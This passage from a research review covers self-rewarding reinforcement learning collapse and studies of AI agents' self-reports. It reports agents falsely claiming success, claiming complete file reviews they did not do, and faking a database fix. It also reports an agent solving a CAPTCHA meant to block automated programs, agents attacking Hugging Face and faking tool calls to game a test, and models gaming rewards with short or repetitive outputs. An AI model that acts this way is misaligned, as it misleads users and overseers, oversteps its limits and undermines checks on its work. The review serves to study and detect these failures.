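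Training a model on some questions can also improve its accuracy on others. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all of its majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy on two other sets of problems still improved. An early rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model is rewarding itself for correct answers.

### Five rewards and how they failed

How a model collapses depends partly on the reward. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five different rewards and tuned the settings for each.

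| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened in one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Very short solutions |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
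| Token-level entropy | A low average entropy | Repetitive text |

The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token solution has one of 0.00003. The entropy rewards instead use the average entropy per token, so the model can improve its reward by adding predictable text. If 50 tokens have an average entropy of 0.6, adding 150 repeated tokens with an entropy of zero lowers the average to 0.15.

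Token-level entropy worked as a reward for Prabhudesai and colleagues. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since four of their five sets had 500 questions or fewer. He and colleagues, using the majority-vote reward, found no collapse within 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but accuracy collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three seeds, and the results for 32 and 512 were the same each time. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, about half as large as with 512. He and colleagues think a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else.

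The same reward can also fail in different ways. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with Intuitor, which rewards average self-certainty. In their runs with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose while accuracy on validation problems fell to zero, a much worse result than the slow decline in the table.

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the settings affect only when it happens. With the majority-vote reward, even their most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. But some of their runs never collapsed. More than 80% of the rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on worked solutions, stayed correct throughout training. For the related base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that share fell almost to zero within 200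 steps. The distilled model might also have collapsed with longer training, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

### Remedies

One remedy is to keep the labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers as labels for the whole run. A model that answers 1 to everything then no longer earns the maximum reward. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was similar to that with changing labels, but wrong labels are never corrected. The researchers also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes. They could choose these problems without an answer key, by how often the original model's solutions agreed.

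Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), a method from Lu and colleagues, prevents a solution from earning a reward just because a few very certain tokens raise its average self-certainty. SIF sorts each solution's tokens from most to least certain and averages self-certainty separately over several parts of this ranking. One solution beats another if it is more certain in enough of those parts, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of the others.

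They trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, using the last checkpoint for SIF and, for the other methods, the checkpoint that did best on validation problems with known answers.

| Model | Untrained | Intuitor | Majority vote | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
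| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF beat Intuitor by 1.3, 4.7 and 1.8 points, even though only Intuitor used labelled problems to choose a checkpoint. But the comparison gives one figure per model and method, with no range over training seeds, so the two smaller leads could be due to chance. SIF also beat training with correct answers on two models. Its reward can't be more accurate than the correct answers, so some of its advantage probably comes from another part of the method, such as which solutions it leaves out of training. Performance may still decline somewhat during SIF training, because the last checkpoint on Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.3 points below the best one.

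A third remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward that keeps the model from settling on one answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large a bonus for rare answers has to be. With G solutions per question, its weight c must exceed

1 / log(G − 1)

Suppose 15 of 16 solutions agree, and each solution earns a bonus of −c log f, where f is the share of solutions that gave the same answer. Each of the 15 earns 1 for matching the majority plus a bonus of c log(16/15), while the remaining one earns only its bonus of c log 16. The rare answer therefore earns more when c log 15 is greater than 1, which means c is above about 0.37.

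This threshold applies if researchers add the bonus before dividing the rewards by the standard deviation of their group, a common step that puts all questions on the same scale. A bonus added after that step has to be about two to three times as large. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the solutions more varied, changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does.

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 500 mathematics problems. Adding it before the division prevented collapse and raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, but lowered accuracy on a single attempt. They also proved that exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because it leaves the order of the answers' probabilities unchanged. On Question B, the common wrong answer would remain the most probable, but the correct one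 would still appear among the samples, where a reliable checker could find it.

The model itself can sometimes act as that checker, if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. trained models to solve puzzles by combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and asked them to check their own expressions. The share of correct rewards fell until about step 200, then recovered to more than half, and the true success rate kept rising. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

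### Detecting a collapse without an answer key

Without labelled answers, none of these remedies reliably detects that a model has started to reward itself for mistakes. SIF and the exploration bonus are meant to prevent a collapse, and the researchers still needed correct answers to check whether these methods had worked. Hwang and Hwang count a problem as collapsed when one answer makes up at least 95% of the samples that contain an answer. This test needs no labels, but it would flag Question A as well as Question B.

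He and colleagues propose measuring how many steps a model lasts before it collapses, as a quick way to predict how much it would gain from training with correct answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer gained more. He and colleagues define a collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, so the measure requires the correct answers, although they say it needs no labels.

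The jumps in reward and KL divergence that Shafayat and colleagues saw can be seen without labels, but nobody in these studies tested them as warning signs on new runs. A high reward is a poor warning by itself, because reward also came close to 1 in the healthy run on 32 problems and settled at around 0.9 on the easiest third of DAPO. KL divergence looks more promising, since it stayed much lower on the easy problems than in the run that collapsed, but researchers would have to decide in advance how large a jump should make them stop a run.

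Engineers could also watch for solutions that become very short or repetitive, or count how many different questions get the same final answer. These checks would catch the most obvious failures, including the model that always answered 1. They wouldn't catch the error on Question B, where the model gives a plausible wrong answer with the same confidence as its correct answer to Question A.

A small set of labelled problems solves most of this. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so it was close to its best when training stopped. With 174 problems and an accuracy of around 30%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a set this size can be used to detect a collapse but not a slight decline.

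## Agents that report their own success

A model's judgement of its own work still matters after training. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. When it stops, it usually reports whether it succeeded. Many users rely on that report because checking every step would take too long.

### Claim precision

Claim precision is the share of claimed successes that an independent check confirms:

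claim precision = confirmed claims / all claims of success

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. One task is to brighten a picture from a slide and save it under a given name. When the agent stops, a program checks that the saved picture is brighter but otherwise much the same.

The stronger agent uses Qwen3.7-plus in three roles: checking whether the task is possible, planning, and operating the desktop. The weaker agent is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Both attempted the same 361 tasks.

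| | Stronger agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that the check confirmed | 267 | 96 |
| Claim precision | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Failed runs that ended in a claim of success | 64 of 71 (90%) | 118 of 248 (48%) |
| Admissions of failure | 0 | 142 |

Claim precision is informative only when compared with the success rate. The stronger agent solved 80.3% of the tasks, so a user who assumed that every run had succeeded would have been right almost as often as the agent's claims were. It claimed success in 92% of the runs that succeeded and 90% of those that failed. For UI-TARS, these shares were 85% and 48%. More than half of UI-TARS's claims were false, but they gave a user more information about which runs had worked than the stronger agent's claims did.

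The difference in admissions may be partly an artefact of the step limit. UI-TARS reached the limit of 100 steps in 147 of its 361 runs. Only five of the 361 ended with neither a claim nor an admission, so at least 142 of the runs that reached the limit ended with one or the other. The agent probably made many of its admissions because it had run out of steps, not because it had noticed a mistake.

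The stronger agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. In one failed run, it wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported the task as done. It was better at recognising an impossible task before starting. Its first stage refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the feasible ones, but all seven it missed ended in a false claim of success.

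The agent's claims of success were also less reliable after long runs. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after more than fifty steps.

### Files that the agent never opened

An agent can also misreport how much work it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files in five tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, for a total of 1,140 runs. A program searched the record of each run for lines of text that occur in only one file, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one such line. An AI judge then compared the agent's report with the list of files counted as read.

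In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these incomplete runs (52.8%) and failed to mention the gap in another 27.5%, so about 80% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Even if agents claimed a complete review in all 366 runs that did cover every file, only 47% of their claims of a complete review would be true (366 / (366 + 409)).

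Every model's context window had room for all the files. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably lead agents to overclaim.

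Ordinary coding work gives a better idea of how common inaccurate reports are. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them, with a sampling error of about ±5 points. That figure includes reports where the work succeeded but the agent explained it wrongly, so it doesn't measure how often the work failed.

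In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database with missing tables. But its new code skipped every command that should have created a table, because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

### False confirmations on web pages

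An agent's report is sometimes wrong because the agent received misleading information. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave browser agents 519 tasks on seven websites. Each agent attempted every task once on the normal site and once on a version the researchers had altered, for example by adding decoys or temporary errors. A program then compared the data on the site's server with what the task required.

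In one kind of alteration, the site returned a success message without saving the agent's change. An agent could have discovered this by reloading the data, but the six main agents failed in 70% of these runs.

Across all the altered sites, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. That is a claim precision of 15% to 46%, although an agent can declare a run finished without claiming success. The agents' overall success rates on these sites were 15% to 45%, so, as with the stronger desktop agent, the declaration added almost nothing to what a user would know from the success rate.

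The study shows how agents respond to faults, not how often real websites have them. People coped better with the same kinds of fault. Their success rate fell by 10 points on a sample of 140 tasks, while the agents' fell by an average of 22.9 points on the full set.

### Formal proofs

Agents reported their own success far more accurately in *AutoformBench*, a test of mathematical proofs by Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026). Nine models tried to prove 341 results from advanced textbooks and lecture notes in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. The agents could run Lean at any time, and at the end they reported "solved" or "unsolved".

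A separate grader then copied each proof into a clean version of the project. It checked that the agent had proved the original statement, had not changed any definitions and had used only permitted assumptions.

Of the 2,969 reports, 2,959 matched the grader's result. In the other ten, the agent falsely claimed success. About 99.4% of the claims of success were correct, and agents reported failure at least 1,259 times. Another 100 runs had no final report, 98 of them from one model, Claude Fable 5.

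Three models appear in both this study and the file reviews and have a report for every run. The table compares their reports on the runs where they fell short.

| Model | Failed proofs with a false claim of success | Incomplete file reviews with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 189 | 62 of 75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 130 | 36 of 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 140 | 56 of 59 |

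The second column of results includes reports that left out the gap, which an agent can't do when it must choose between "solved" and "unsolved". Even so, the choice of model can't explain such a large contrast. How accurately an agent reports its work depends heavily on the task and the tools.

### Is a decisive check enough?

One explanation is that Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so an agent is unlikely to misjudge its own work.

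Arnal and colleagues tested some agents without the tools that run Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 of 72 problems, down from 43 or 44 with the tools, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1, down from between 36 and 38. The researchers didn't publish the accuracy of the agents' reports in these runs, so the experiment shows that Lean's feedback helps agents find proofs but doesn't show whether it makes their reports accurate.

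The other studies suggest that access to a good check isn't enough to make agents report accurately. In the file reviews, an agent could have compared a list of all the files with those it had opened. The browser agents could have reloaded the saved data. In the Lean tasks, by contrast, checking was part of the work. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on each of the 72 problems, and the agent compiled its proof in all 432 runs. Agents may report accurately when they have to run a check to make progress and that check is almost the same as the grader's.

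The form of the report could also matter, since the Lean agents had to choose explicitly between success and failure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the stronger desktop agent could also declare failure and never did. A direct test would be to give the same agents the same theorems with and without Lean and compare the accuracy of their reports.

### How much self-checking helps

An agent's checks can improve its work even when they are a poor basis for its final report. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers used AI judges to find when each agent first had a complete solution, then rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on it.

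The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between that solution and the end of the run, with individual agents gaining 14.6 to 36.5 points. The gain reflects everything the agents did after that solution, so self-checking may account for only part of it.

On average, the agents detected 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of correct ones. Suppose that 30 out of 100 first solutions are correct, which is roughly what the study's averages imply:

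| First solution | Self-check finds an error | Self-check finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (30) | 3 | 27 |
| Wrong (70) | 43 | 27 |

The self-check is right in 43 of the 46 cases (93%) where it finds an error. When it finds none, the solution is correct in 27 of 54 cases (50%). The measured averages were 92.7% and 51.5%. An agent therefore has good reason to act on a failed check, but a passed check is weak evidence that the work is right.

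The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected. In the example, that would raise the number of correct solutions from 30 to 51. If the agents wouldn't have found those errors otherwise, self-checking could explain most of the 25.4-point gain.

Luo and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's success at repairing errors and its final accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks that repair matters, because every repaired solution also counts towards final accuracy and there are only ten agents.

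A training experiment gives better evidence that checking is a useful skill. Luo and colleagues had three smaller models write first solutions, then had a stronger model check and repair them. Training the smaller models on these checks and repairs raised their accuracy by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Their accuracy was also 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than when the same models were trained on the stronger model's complete solutions.

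### Why the checker must be independent

An agent that misreads a requirement is likely to build the same mistake into its test. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, gets 60 right, misreads the requirement in 20, and makes a slip, such as a typing error, in the other 20. Its own tests catch 90% of the slips but none of the misreadings, so 22 wrong solutions pass. Claim precision, the share of reported successes that are correct, is then 60/82, or 73%. Even if the agent repeats its tests until they catch every slip, precision rises only to 75%. A checker that uses the correct requirement and catches 90% of both kinds of error would raise precision to 60/64, or 94%.

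In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared combinations of models and harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They reviewed all 45 failures by the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In 35 of these failures, the agent reported that it had verified every requirement. The other ten ended without a final report. The agent solved the remaining 18 tasks, so its claim precision was at most 18/53, or 34%. On the Lean proofs, Kimi K3 got 339 of 340 reports right.

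In one of the failed tasks, the agent had to design a simple games console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. It couldn't see the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the model's output with the design's. It fixed most of the differences. It then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design, found no difference and took this as proof that the output was perfect. The grader, which had the reference, found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

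Before the agent finished, the openJiuwen harness prompted it to recheck all the requirements. The agent spent seven more turns on this but used the same faulty comparison. In another harness, the same model fixed the remaining defect and passed every test.

The problem resembles training on a model's majority answer, which reinforces a mistake when most samples share it. A checker needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation of the task, which a second AI model may not have. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of a file review to other agents, the agents covered every file more often, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, still had misleading reports. Kumar and colleagues found that an AI judge that looked at one screenshot did no better than chance.

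Records of what an agent did can provide some of that evidence. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's preceding work. On 419 reports, its macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight) was 93%. Simply asking the same model to look for unfaithful claims gave about 80%.

Kumar and colleagues' monitor looks for signs of trouble during a run, such as repeated actions and unusually long reasoning, and doesn't use the agent's report. At one setting, it detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised a false alarm in about 7% of successful runs. It can't detect a misunderstanding that produces none of these signs. In one document-editing task, the agent correctly followed a plan that was based on the wrong text styles and would have scored only 0.29 out of 1.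 The same agent scored 0.99 with the right content.

### When the checker is wrong

Independent checkers can also be faulty. The stronger desktop agent scored zero on one task because the benchmark's checking program crashed. Counting that run as a success would raise the agent's claim precision to at most 81.0%, which would hardly change the main result.

A wrong requirement can be more serious. One textbook formula behind *AutoformBench* was missing two factors of ½, and the researchers corrected it before using it as a target. If they had copied it as printed, the grader would have required a proof of a false statement, and an agent that correctly reported failure would have looked incapable.

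A checker that looks only at the result can also reward behaviour that a user wouldn't want. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two runs ended there and scored zero. The third harness, openJiuwen, automatically prompted the agent to continue, so it used speech recognition to solve the audio CAPTCHA and finished the task. That run got full marks, though a user might well have preferred the agent to stop.

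Checking how an agent worked requires a record that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Any check that relied on those transcripts could have credited the agents with work they never did.
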